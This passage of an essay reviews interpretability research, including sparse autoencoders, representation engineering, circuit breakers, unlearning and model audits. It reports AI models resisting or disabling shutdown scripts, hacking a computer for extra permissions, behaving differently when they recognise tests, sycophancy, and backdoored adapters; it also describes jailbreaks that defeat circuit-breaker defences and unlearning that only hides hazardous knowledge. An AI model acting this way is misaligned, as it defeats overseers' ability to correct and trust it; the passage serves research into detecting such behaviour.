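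In another experiment on the same model, Anthropic used an SAE to study cases in which the model hacked its own computer to get more permissions, and found active features for security risks and unsafe code. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because the features had helped it detect risky actions and avoid them. The labels were accurate, but making the model safer also required knowing how the rest of the network used the features.

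### Features for a bad character

Models trained on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure computer code, sometimes start to misbehave in general. Researchers discovered this by asking the models ordinary questions, without looking inside them. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tried to explain it by comparing SAE features in GPT-4o before and after such training. Several features became more active. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, associated with morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and its activity helped predict which models would turn out misaligned.

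An SAE was a sensible tool here because nobody knew in advance what to look for. The result also offered an explanation for the puzzling fact that training a model on bad code leads it to give bad advice on other subjects. On this account, the training pushes the model towards a kind of character it had already learned from its training text, and the bad advice is part of that character.

The researchers restored good behaviour by training the model on a few hundred examples of good answers, which a developer could have tried without knowing about the feature. Now that researchers know what to look for, an ordinary probe might also be enough to watch for it. The work explained the problem and perhaps provided an early warning, but developers could already detect it by questioning the model and fix it with more training.

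### Can an AI model do the work?

All these projects needed skilled people, and circuit analysis has been especially slow. A November 2026 MIT blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues, suggested that such work could take less expert time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the weights of small networks as lists of numbers and worked out what each network did. In the experiments listed in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Astra named the games that four networks played and repaired a network that drove a simulated car but stalled at a ramp. After Astra changed 3.5% of that network's 171,664 weights, the car succeeded in all 1,024 trials.

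Astra did worse with language models. In four attempts, it failed each time to tell from the weights which of two small models was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. When Astra could inspect the models' attention, it identified the sycophantic model in all three pairs.

A team at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days checking the claims. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that Astra could name the games, 12 times out of 12, and did no better than chance when the team shuffled the weights. The team then trained networks on three new games. Astra reliably located things on the board but mostly missed the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. A person can see the same layout in a simple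 heatmap of the first layer's weights.

The team also gave Astra pairs of small language models, or pairs of adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour), and asked which one was bad. Astra could read the weights but not run any code.

| What was wrong with the bad one | Astra's correct answers |
|---|---|
| Poisoned data throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Poisoned data in extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
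| An adapter that made the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of reasoning effort |

Someone tossing a coin would get at least 7 out of 10 about one time in six, but at least 23 out of 32 only one time in 100. Astra never found a trigger or described what a bad model did. Even its perfect score depended partly on mistaking some rare tokens with unusual weights for the trigger, when they were probably traces of the gibberish that the attack made the model produce. An inspector could use such results to decide which models to examine more closely, but not to determine what is wrong with them.

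The most publicised result was a repair to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of room to answer. Astra edited 131,072 of its weights, and its score on 500 maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, worked out what the edit did in each of the two layers it touched:

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

W contains the output weights of 64 neurons, and u is a direction of length 1. The edit multiplies the weights' component along u by 1 − 6 = −5, which reverses a signal and makes it five times stronger. Syed found that this signal was 40–56% larger when the model was looping than when it finished, which suggests that Astra had found something relevant to the fault.

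Simpler fixes achieved most of the improvement. Turning off the model's thinking mode gave 41.0%. Several minutes of ordinary training, which changed only 1,398 weights, gave 45.7% when answers could run to 32,768 tokens, compared with 52.1% for Astra's edit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the trained edit scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%. Adding a trained edit of 139,750 weights to Astra's, at half strength, gave 62.2%, more than either achieved alone, so Astra's edit contributed something that a few minutes of training did not.

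Astra may not have reached this result through understanding. It could run the model up to 50 times while working, and *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit which improves a score "may have been found by search rather than by understanding". *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) argues that a fixed procedure can make many such edits without a language model. Yao's procedure picked the right kind of repair 83.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a language model other than Astra that had 27 billion weights and the same tools.

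One part of the episode does look like a benefit of earlier research. While analysing small language models, Astra multiplied weight matrices to find the attention heads that copy earlier text, a published interpretability method that nobody had mentioned to it. Nanda, whom Goworek and colleagues cite, thought Astra was best seen as "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research". If AI models can apply the field's methods with little effort, those methods become more valuable, including some that were too laborious for people to use often.

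### What belongs on the record?

What the field has delivered also depends on what counts as mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott include saliency maps among their five examples of its failures. Saliency maps show which inputs a decision is sensitive to, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), the field's own review, treats that as a separate line of research. Casper and Nanda both co-wrote it, so the definition doesn't only suit the field's defenders. Saliency maps should therefore come off the list, which leaves four examples.

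In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers the charge that interpretability does not lead to better models. His first example is a 2013 method by Zeiler and Fergus that helped produce a leading image classifier. Potts calls it an attribution method, which puts it in the same broad family as saliency maps, so its success should not be credited to mechanistic interpretability if the failures of saliency maps are not held against it.

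Potts argues more broadly that every major innovation in AI came from studying how networks learn and behave. For example, researchers noticed that attention heads often give a lot of weight to a token that carries little information, a pattern called an attention sink, and this work led to better designs. Potts admits that much of this research was informal and relied on intuition, but maintains that "it is still interpretability work".

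A result can count even if the analysis behind it was informal. But if any careful look at a network counts, so does most debugging, and the field would almost certainly show a return. A narrower test is whether researchers identified what some internal part does and used that knowledge to make the improvement. Work on attention sinks passes if it established what the heads were doing and the new design relied on it. Another of Potts's examples, induction heads, passes more easily. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Researchers used their discovery to design alternatives to the standard language model that were better at this kind of copying. Potts also credits interpretability "in a broad sense" with better ways of representing each word's position in a text. That example is weaker because the analysis he describes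 is mostly about how a design performs.

These improvements are evidence against "roughly nonexistent" as a claim about research in general. They are less desirable as results of safety funding because they make models more capable, which is one of the harms Segerie feared.

On safety, Potts concedes nearly all of the critics' case. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for the sycophancy. Potts wrote that August that he still had no success story, and that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to stop being enough. The work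 on Sonnet 4.5, which came out the following month, shows why those tests might fall short. But it only partly answers the critics, because the method that worked was a simple subtraction.

### A fair yardstick

Defenders often ask for patience. Potts observes that number theory looked useless until modern encryption, and that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end. But these examples are also selected successes, and they leave out the many obscure fields that stayed obscure. The circuits articles appeared in 2020, which is too recent to expect a finished science, but it is reasonable to expect some results that other methods could not have produced with as few resources, and some sign that such results are becoming more common.

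Marks doubts that complete and exact explanations would be much more valuable than vague ones, so he thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate explanations should be useful already. That standard is reasonable for a tool meant to flag a suspicious model, but too strict for a goal such as enumerative safety, where a list of a model's features might be very useful if complete but barely useful if 90% complete. Funders who pay for the more ambitious goal need other evidence of progress, such as explanations that keep predicting a model's behaviour on untested inputs.

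Researchers should compare interpretability methods for practical work with the best simple method, given the same model access, time and budget. They should choose the task before they see the results, and report failed attempts. SAEs looked impressive for more than a year partly because few people made such comparisons. Explanations also deserve credit, as with OpenAI's persona features, but researchers should report them separately from practical gains. Other safety research should face the same test. A headcount can show that interpretability has about as many people as evaluations, but nobody has a good measure of which group has prevented more harm per person.

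One participant in the exchange with Marks thought that people can answer many questions about why a model did something without looking inside it, but that this may not last as models improve. Researchers could test this by repeating the auditing game every year on a current model. Two sets of teams would get the same number of hours and the same training data, prompts and ordinary search tools, but only one set would also get interpretability tools. If the teams without interpretability tools did as well year after year, this would support Hendrycks and Hiscott's case much more strongly than a list of past disappointments does.

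## Does starting from the top work better?

Hendrycks and Hiscott want interpretability researchers to start from high-level concepts, and they recommend representation engineering as the method. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the approach and set out its standard procedure in *Representation Engineering*. Hendrycks is the paper's last author, usually the position of a project's senior researcher. His role is no reason to distrust the results, but he and Hiscott ask funders to judge mechanistic interpretability on its track record, and representation engineering should be judged the same way.

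### From contrasting prompts to a direction

A survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), divides the method into reading, which locates a concept in the network's activations, and control, which changes the activations to alter behaviour. For honesty, the steps are:

1. Write contrasting prompts. Each pair contains the same true statement, but one prompt tells the model to be honest and the other tells it to be dishonest.
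2. Run both prompts and record the activations at one layer, at the same word of the statement. Call them h⁺ and h⁻.
3. Subtract one from the other, d = h⁺ − h⁻. Both prompts contain the same statement, so most of what the activations hold about its subject cancels out.
4. Find the main direction of difference, which is the vector v of length 1 that makes the sum of (v · d)² over all pairs as large as possible.
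5. Read the concept in a new activation x by projecting it onto v, which gives the score v · x.
6. Steer by adding the direction back, x′ = x + c·v, where c sets the strength. To remove the concept, subtract x's own component along v, x′ = x − (v · x)v.

For step 4, Zou and colleagues use principal component analysis, a standard way to find the line along which data vary most. The method normally starts by subtracting the average, which here would remove the difference they are looking for, so they first reverse the sign of every other d. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

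Suppose the activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, and the researchers used two statements:

| Prompt | Activation | Score v · x |
|---|---|---|
| Statement 1, honest | (5.4, 5.8) | 7.8 |
| Statement 1, dishonest | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| Statement 2, honest | (7.6, 3.2) | 8.0 |
| Statement 2, dishonest | (3, 1) | 3.0 |

The differences, (3.4, 3.8) and (4.6, 2.2), point in somewhat different directions. Their main direction is v = (0.8, 0.6), which gives the scores in the last column. A new answer with activation (3, 3) scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.2. This is below the midpoint of 5.4, so the detector classifies the answer as dishonest. Adding 3v moves the activation to (5.4, 4.8) and raises the score to 7.2. Removing the component along v instead leaves (−0.36, 0.48), which scores 0.

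Researchers can use the method without knowing which neurons produce the difference, or how. That means it takes far less work than the months spent on Chinchilla's multiple-choice heads, but it also means someone has to think of the concept first.

### The honesty results

The honesty direction distinguished honest prompts from dishonest ones more than 90% of the time on new statements. Zou and colleagues then turned to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Models are usually scored on which of several answers they assign the highest probability as text, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 averaged 32% this way. Choosing the answer that scored highest along a truthfulness direction gave 57–61%, depending on the examples used to find the direction.

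Zou and colleagues conclude that the models often know the right answer but fail to give it, and they call this dishonesty. The gap is real, but a model can assign a high probability to a misconception because people often write it, without any intention to deceive. Much of the gap also closed without access to activations when the researchers asked the models to rate how truthful each answer was, which raised the average score to 47%. In the 13-billion-weight model, the ratings scored 50.3%, while reading the activations scored between 49.6% and 54.2%.

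Steering raised the ordinary score as well, though by very different amounts:

| Method | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Add one fixed honesty direction | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Compute a new direction for each input | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Train a small adapter towards such directions | 42.3% | 47.5% |

The paper's headline improvement of 18.1 percentage points comes from calculating a new direction for each input, which takes more than three times as much computation to run. The fixed direction people usually have in mind raised the score by 3 points in one model and 6.5 in the other. These gains are smaller, but telling the models to be more truthful did not raise the score at all.

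Zou and colleagues also compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how good or bad a situation is for the people in it. Logistic regression, the usual method for training a probe, found the direction that classified situations most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing that direction hardly changed the model's behaviour. Another direction worked well for both classifying situations and steering the model, but removing it hardly reduced the model's accuracy. So a top-down researcher can find an accurate direction that the network does not use, just as a circuit researcher can find parts that don't matter. For this reason, Zou and colleagues recommend testing a direction in several ways.

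They also steered models playing text-based games in which cheating and grabbing power can increase the reward. Across 30 games, adapters trained against immorality and power-seeking lowered the scores for both by about 4–7% and reduced game reward little or not at all. The effect was modest, and the models were from 2023.

One result concerns how concepts relate to each other. Risk depends on how likely bad outcomes are and how bad they would be, so the researchers read probability and utility from the activations, combined them using the textbook formula, and compared the result with a direct reading of risk. With the calculated risks on a logarithmic scale, the two measures rose together in a roughly straight line, most clearly in the earlier layers. This suggests that the directions are related in the same way as the concepts, but it does not show that the network calculates risk with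 that formula.

### Circuit breakers under attack

In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott credit representation engineering with making models more honest, more robust to attack and able to unlearn dangerous knowledge. The robustness claim rests mainly on circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), with Hendrycks again as last author. Despite the name, the method does not involve finding a circuit. Researchers collect text in which a model goes along with harmful requests, then train an adapter to minimise

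max(0, cosine(h, h′)) on harmful text + ‖h − h′‖ on harmless text

where h is the original model's activation and h′ is the new one. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activations on harmful text well away from where they used to point, and leaves the others roughly in place. A model that begins a harmful answer tends to break off into nonsense, whichever trick persuaded it to begin.

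This cut two open models' compliance with harmful requests by roughly 90% under attacks that the training had not included, and barely affected their other abilities. But Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), made a few simple changes to an attack that alters the numbers representing the input words, and it then succeeded every time. That attack requires the model's weights, but ordinary conversation can also be effective. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), human testers attacked circuit breakers and other defences over several turns of chat. They succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported single-digit failure rates in automated, one-message tests.

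A defence that stops most automated attacks is still useful, and few other defences have survived determined people.

### Forgetting or hiding?

Unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model forget something dangerous while it keeps everything else. Li, Pan and colleagues, also working with Hendrycks, published a test for it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Their own unlearning method trains the model to minimise

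‖h′ − c·u‖² on hazardous text + α‖h′ − h‖² on ordinary text

where u is a random direction, c is a fixed strength and α sets the balance. Hazardous text should then produce activations that mean nothing to later layers. In a 7-billion-weight model, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 44% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while general knowledge dropped by about a point.

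But the knowledge was still in the models. Łucki, Wei and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), recovered most of the hazardous abilities from models treated in this way, either by removing particular directions from the activations or by training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger ran a broader test in October 2024, described in 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then asked about other facts that nobody could infer from them. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

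In the second of their two November 2026 articles, Shone and Dunlap explain how knowledge can survive unlearning. They examined 23 publicly available unlearned models, using WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions. The standard test asks for a letter from A to D, and some of the models looked close to guessing on it. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probability that each model gave to the text of each answer. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

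They found two main ways in which the knowledge had been merely covered up:

- **Disruption on sight.** In the models that did best on the standard test, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly than before on cybersecurity text, but stayed weak on other text. Their output disrupts the calculation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off.
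- **Suppression near the end.** Four other methods left the model apparently working out the answer in its middle layers and pushing it down just before the output. Neurons that were already active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times stronger, and hundreds of times stronger with one of the methods, so performance suffered on other subjects too.

A model of this size has about 460,000 neurons. 凤凰网 reports that in some cases, resetting a few dozen of them to their earlier state made suppressed answers rank first again. Resetting random neurons, a baseline of a kind many earlier studies lacked, did almost nothing.

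The test measures whether a model ranks the right answer first, and Shone and Dunlap did not check whether these models could help anyone carry out an attack. Hiding may also be enough for a company that keeps its weights private and offers the model only through a website, but it is much less useful for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

Bottom-up methods still have the problem. *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) found SAE features for hazardous concepts in a small Gemma 2 model and clamped them to chosen values, which made the model worse at answering harmful questions but not harmless ones. The paper presented this as a reason for renewed optimism about SAEs. But clamping acts on activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

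Permanently removing knowledge from a model may be hard at any level of description, because one neuron can help produce both dangerous and harmless facts. The neuron that adds "John" when the model names the password cracker John the Ripper also adds it when the model names the Gospel writer. Shone and Dunlap suspect that a trained model may be unable to forget cybersecurity knowledge beyond the particular text it was trained to forget, and they suggest keeping such knowledge separate from the start of training.

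### Does one direction lose the edge cases?

Hendrycks and Hiscott object that short explanations drop rare cases, but a direction is itself a very short explanation. In the two-dimensional example, the activations (3, 3) and (9, −5) are far apart, but both score 4.2 along v, so a detector based only on that score can't distinguish them. In a real model, the score reduces an activation made up of thousands of numbers to a single number.

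Some of the resulting errors appear in the original paper. Zou and colleagues had a model play a student who had received a D− and could get away with claiming a higher grade. In one answer, the student admits to the D− but adds that it "may be tempting to lie and say that I did better". The detector flagged part of that remark, although the answer was honest. Their immorality detector similarly responded to the words "use the gun" in a harmless passage. The directions seem to respond to mentions of lying or violence as well as to the acts themselves, and Zou and colleagues concede that the immorality detector may not reliably track intent.

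Steering has similar problems. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured its effect on each input as well as on average. The effect varied widely, and for some behaviours it was the opposite of what was intended on many inputs. An average can hide this. If steering raises a score by 2 on 70 prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 30, the average is still a gain of 1.1. They also found that some directions partly reflected incidental features of the training examples, such as which answer letter appeared, and that several stopped working well after reasonable changes to the prompt.

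Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions the assumption behind the arithmetic. If directions stand for concepts, adding more of a direction should give more of its concept, and adding two directions should give both. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered well towards their own task, but their sum steered towards a third, unrelated task.

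Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, and a direction taken from honest and dishonest prompts may behave much better. Like the rhyming couplet from Claude, the vectors show only that such cases exist. But because they exist, an engineer who has tested an honesty direction at strength 3 cannot assume that strength 6 gives twice the honesty. Hewitt accepts that steering and simple probes often work, and wants people to choose methods by strong tests of what they do, whatever the theory behind them.

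SAE features are not obviously more dependable. Anthropic researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread in May 2026 assembled ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. Within each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when the researchers steered with it. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, all three candidates seemed to be about blue, but the researchers could tell them apart after looking more closely at what activated them and what they affected.

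Directions do miss edge cases, and nobody has shown that they miss fewer than circuits do. They are easier to fix, though, because a researcher who finds a failure can write prompts that cover it and compute a new direction the same afternoon. Computing a direction for each input also helps, which probably explains why that method did so much better on TruthfulQA, but neither remedy covers cases that nobody has thought of.

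### Neurons against trained tools

Most comparisons of the two approaches, including AxBench, have tested simple directions against SAEs. Shone and Dunlap used the model's own neurons instead. The evidence for choosing a concept's neurons came from the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions, and the J-lens, a tool that shows which words a neuron's output makes more likely. An AI agent or a simple similarity search made the choice, so the method needed no further training or labelled examples.

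The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they did about as well as trained methods. Top-down methods are therefore usually better for detection when there are examples to train on. Neurons might be useful for detecting a new kind of harm, for which nobody has collected examples yet.

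The neurons did best in an audit. Shone and Dunlap gathered 68 adapters, of which 58 gave a model some hidden behaviour and 10 did not. Some made the model believe false facts or cheat for higher scores. Others gave hints about a secret word but denied it when someone guessed correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 acted as auditor, without being told what each adapter did, and examined each of the 58 three times with each set of tools:

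| What the auditor could use | Correct findings |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the main directions in which the adapter had changed the model | 61% |
| Both of these, and readings from neurons | 75% |

One adapter made the model bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings still identified it in all three attempts. Shone and Dunlap think neurons help because extra training mostly reuses neurons whose roles were already settled, so an auditor can compare each neuron before and after that training.

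Steering along broad directions accounted for 21 points of the improvement and neurons for another 14, but the order matters because the neurons might have revealed some of what the directions had already shown. These figures do not include an auditor with neurons alone. The researchers also knew what every adapter did, and a copy of the auditor's own model graded the answers against their descriptions of the adapters. In a real audit, there would be no such descriptions of the hidden behaviours. Still, the audit compares each set of tools on the same models, which few studies in the field have done.

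### Translating activations into words

Top-down methods find directions for concepts that someone has already thought to look for. Researchers have recently tried to get around this limit by training language models to describe activations in plain English.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models they call *Activation Oracles* to answer questions about another model's activations, which are inserted into the oracle's input. The training questions had known answers, such as what instructions the other model had received or which words came next. The researchers then tested the oracles on new kinds of question. The oracles could identify things that extra training had put into a model, including bad tendencies, even when the text gave no sign of them. The oracles' own training had included no activations from such models. On four auditing tasks, the best oracles did at least as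 well as earlier methods that use the model's internals.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispensed with the questions and answers. Their method uses two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser V, turns an activation h into a passage of text. The other, the reconstructor R, turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for making

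‖h − R(V(h))‖²

as small as possible. This is the same idea as an SAE, with a paragraph of English in place of a list of features. If the text left out what mattered, the reconstructor would have nothing to work from.

The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models that the researchers tried, picking up details such as a user's job or gender where the conversation implied them. Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model seemed to have recognised a test without saying so in writing. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it, and sometimes succeeded even without the training data. Success without that data is useful because SAEs had looked less necessary in the hidden-objective game of 2025, where searching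 the training data also worked well.

The verbaliser's explanations may be fluent but contain false details. Suppose the activation comes from a question about repairing a boat engine, and the verbaliser writes that a Norwegian fisherman wants to fix an engine. If the reconstructor uses only the mention of the engine, training does not penalise the false detail about the fisherman. Worse, the two copies could develop a private code in which "Norwegian" stands for something else, so that the reconstruction is excellent but the reader is misled. Both copies start out with ordinary English, which makes a code less likely, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training gives no explicit incentive for explanations to be faithful or even readable. An oracle trained on questions has a related weakness, because it can often produce a plausible guess when it cannot find an answer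 in the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, such as changing the prompt. This is sensible, because a translation alone is limited evidence. An auditor can use it as a tip and then look for evidence elsewhere. A translation also describes only what an activation contains at one point in the network, not how the network produced it.

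### Rivals or stages?

Representation engineers and circuit researchers study almost the same operations, though they describe their work as opposites. Steering adds c·v, a fixed vector times a chosen strength, to an activation, much as a neuron adds a·w, a fixed vector times the neuron's own activation. Shone and Dunlap therefore describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. The difference is that steering with a fixed direction adds it to every input at the same strength, while the network has learned when to add each neuron's vector and how much. Much of what fixed steering gets wrong comes from adding the direction in the wrong contexts.

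This makes it natural to use the two approaches in sequence. In two of the unlearning methods, hazardous questions shifted the model's activations in a common direction. Removing it raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%, according to 凤凰网. Finding the shift was top-down work of the kind Hendrycks recommends, and it was enough to reveal that the knowledge was still there. Tracing the neurons then showed how different training methods had hidden it. A circuit researcher starting from all 460,000 neurons, with no behaviour in mind, would have had a much harder time.

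The approaches compete for staff and money, and for a concept that someone can already name, it is usually better to look for a direction first. This takes relatively little work, and the subtraction that removed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested is as good an example of practical value as circuit researchers can offer. Hendrycks and Hiscott go further, arguing that safety researchers can set objectives and check a model's compliance "at the representational level" without needing a mechanism. Unlearning, one of their own examples of success, supports that argument poorly. Several methods seemed to remove knowledge because the models scored low afterward, but a closer look inside the models showed that many of the methods had left it in place.

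## Should researchers seek full understanding or useful partial tools?

Hendrycks and Hiscott published their criticism in May 2025. By December 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both stopped treating a complete explanation of a model as their main goal. Both teams continued to look inside models, and some researchers, including Leo Gao at OpenAI, still think complete explanation is worth pursuing. Much of the disagreement is about how long researchers have before AI systems become dangerous.

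### The brain scan and its deadline

A month before the critics' article, Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, described the "MRI for AI" as a general check-up that would probably find a wide range of faults in a model, such as a tendency to lie or seek power, or weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. Developers would scan the model, retrain it and scan it again, much as doctors scan a patient before and after treatment. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

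Amodei expected the scan to take five to ten years, but he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so the scan might come years too late. He therefore wanted other companies, academics and especially neuroscientists to put more effort into interpretability. He also argued that controls on chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of that time to get interpretability ready.

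In a May 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda wrote that he did not expect current research, on interpretability or anything else, to produce a highly reliable way to check whether a superhuman system is safe. Interpretability tools can miss signs of deception, but he still thought the work was worth funding as one of several layers of defence.

How much a layer adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and a probe misses 30%. If the misses are unrelated, only 6% of deceptive models get past both. If the probe misses every model that the tests miss, 20% still get through and the probe adds nothing. Nanda sets interpretability an easier target than Amodei's scan, but his position still requires evidence that the tools catch problems that other methods miss.

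### DeepMind's stand-in tasks

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that DeepMind's team had moved away from "the ambitious goal of complete reverse-engineering". The team had found progress towards it disappointing, both in its own work and in other people's. SAEs still left large errors, and networks often compensated when researchers removed a part. Models now also worked through long chains of reasoning and used tools, which most existing methods handled badly. But these models also showed behaviour that safety researchers could previously only theorise about, such as acting differently when they recognised a test.

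Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind say in a footnote that networks seem to have some legible structure, which explains the main factors in their behaviour, and "a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" that also matters for performance. They think the field's successes have come from the legible part. This is close to Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that short explanations lose the edge cases, which Nanda's team had spent years trying to disprove. But the team is willing to leave the tail unexplained if it can limit the harm the tail does.

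They propose instead that each project be tied to a "proxy task", a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can test yet. For example, researchers want future models to behave the same whether or not they are being tested. They cannot experiment on future models, so they take a current model that recognises tests and try to suppress the effect of that recognition. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests rose from 0% to about 8%.

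A proxy task can also measure understanding. If researchers think they know why a model deceives a user, they can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop it, then test that prediction. Nanda and colleagues warn that any proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could get an excellent score but miss a model that deceives people more carefully.

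### Simple methods and two-week limits

The team's rule is to start with the simplest method that might work and try something more complicated only if that fails. Its main example is an investigation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini was solving maths problems on a computer that would shut down before the model finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown.

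The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that what looked like self-preservation was an attempt to follow two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took top priority, the model always complied. They did not need to examine its activations. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

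For open-ended work, Nanda and colleagues try to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising. Researchers can follow their curiosity during that time, but at the end they should look for an objective task on which their insight makes a difference. If they can't find one, the team recommends at most one fixed-length extension. The team accepts that some work, such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer.

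One project they supervised shows how this can work. Researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with the original model it was made from, and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders. The original model could reconsider quite well if someone else wrote "Wait", but was bad at judging when to do it. The researchers then built a hybrid in which the original model wrote the text and the reasoning model only decided when to reconsider. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers had not planned this test at the start, but it was much better evidence for their idea than a plausible explanation of the sentences.

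Nanda and colleagues say that the broader programme is not mechanistic interpretability. It includes any use of a model's internals, even without understanding, and any attempt to understand a model, even from its text alone. This makes the team's future successes harder to use as evidence in the debate, because a good result from reading a model's reasoning would not show much about the value of studying circuits.

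### Why aim for a complete explanation?

Leo Gao replied four days later with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values as it runs. Each attempt gives the programmer a little information, which can be misleading. A proper debugger lets the programmer stop the program and inspect its state, and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects a full account of a network's mechanisms to help in the same way, especially when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they might if a model is scheming.

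Gao also argues that understanding should last longer than a fix that merely works. Someone who repairs software by changing settings until the fault disappears can't tell when it will return. The subtraction that made Sonnet 4.5 stop noticing tests has this weakness, since nobody knows how the model recognises a test and the next model may do it differently. But a detailed account of one model might not apply to the next one either, so Gao's argument depends on the lessons applying beyond the particular circuits they came from.

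A commenter on the essay objects that complete understanding is impossible even for someone with unlimited time to study each question. To be certain of one answer, that person would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could change it. The commenter asks how aiming only to be fairly confident would differ from the pragmatic approach. Gao concedes that full understanding might not be possible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies the bet.

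Another commenter gives what may be a better argument for the ambitious work. If developers use a warning signal to correct a model, they also reward changes that hide the problem from the signal. With Amodei's repeated scans, for example, a model might start passing them without becoming safer. A developer who understood what caused the problem could correct the cause instead, and might be harder to fool.

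### Training a model to be readable

Gao's main evidence that the ambitious approach is making progress is a set of models built to be easy to study. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The method works as follows:

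1. After each training step, keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The number kept falls gradually during training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.
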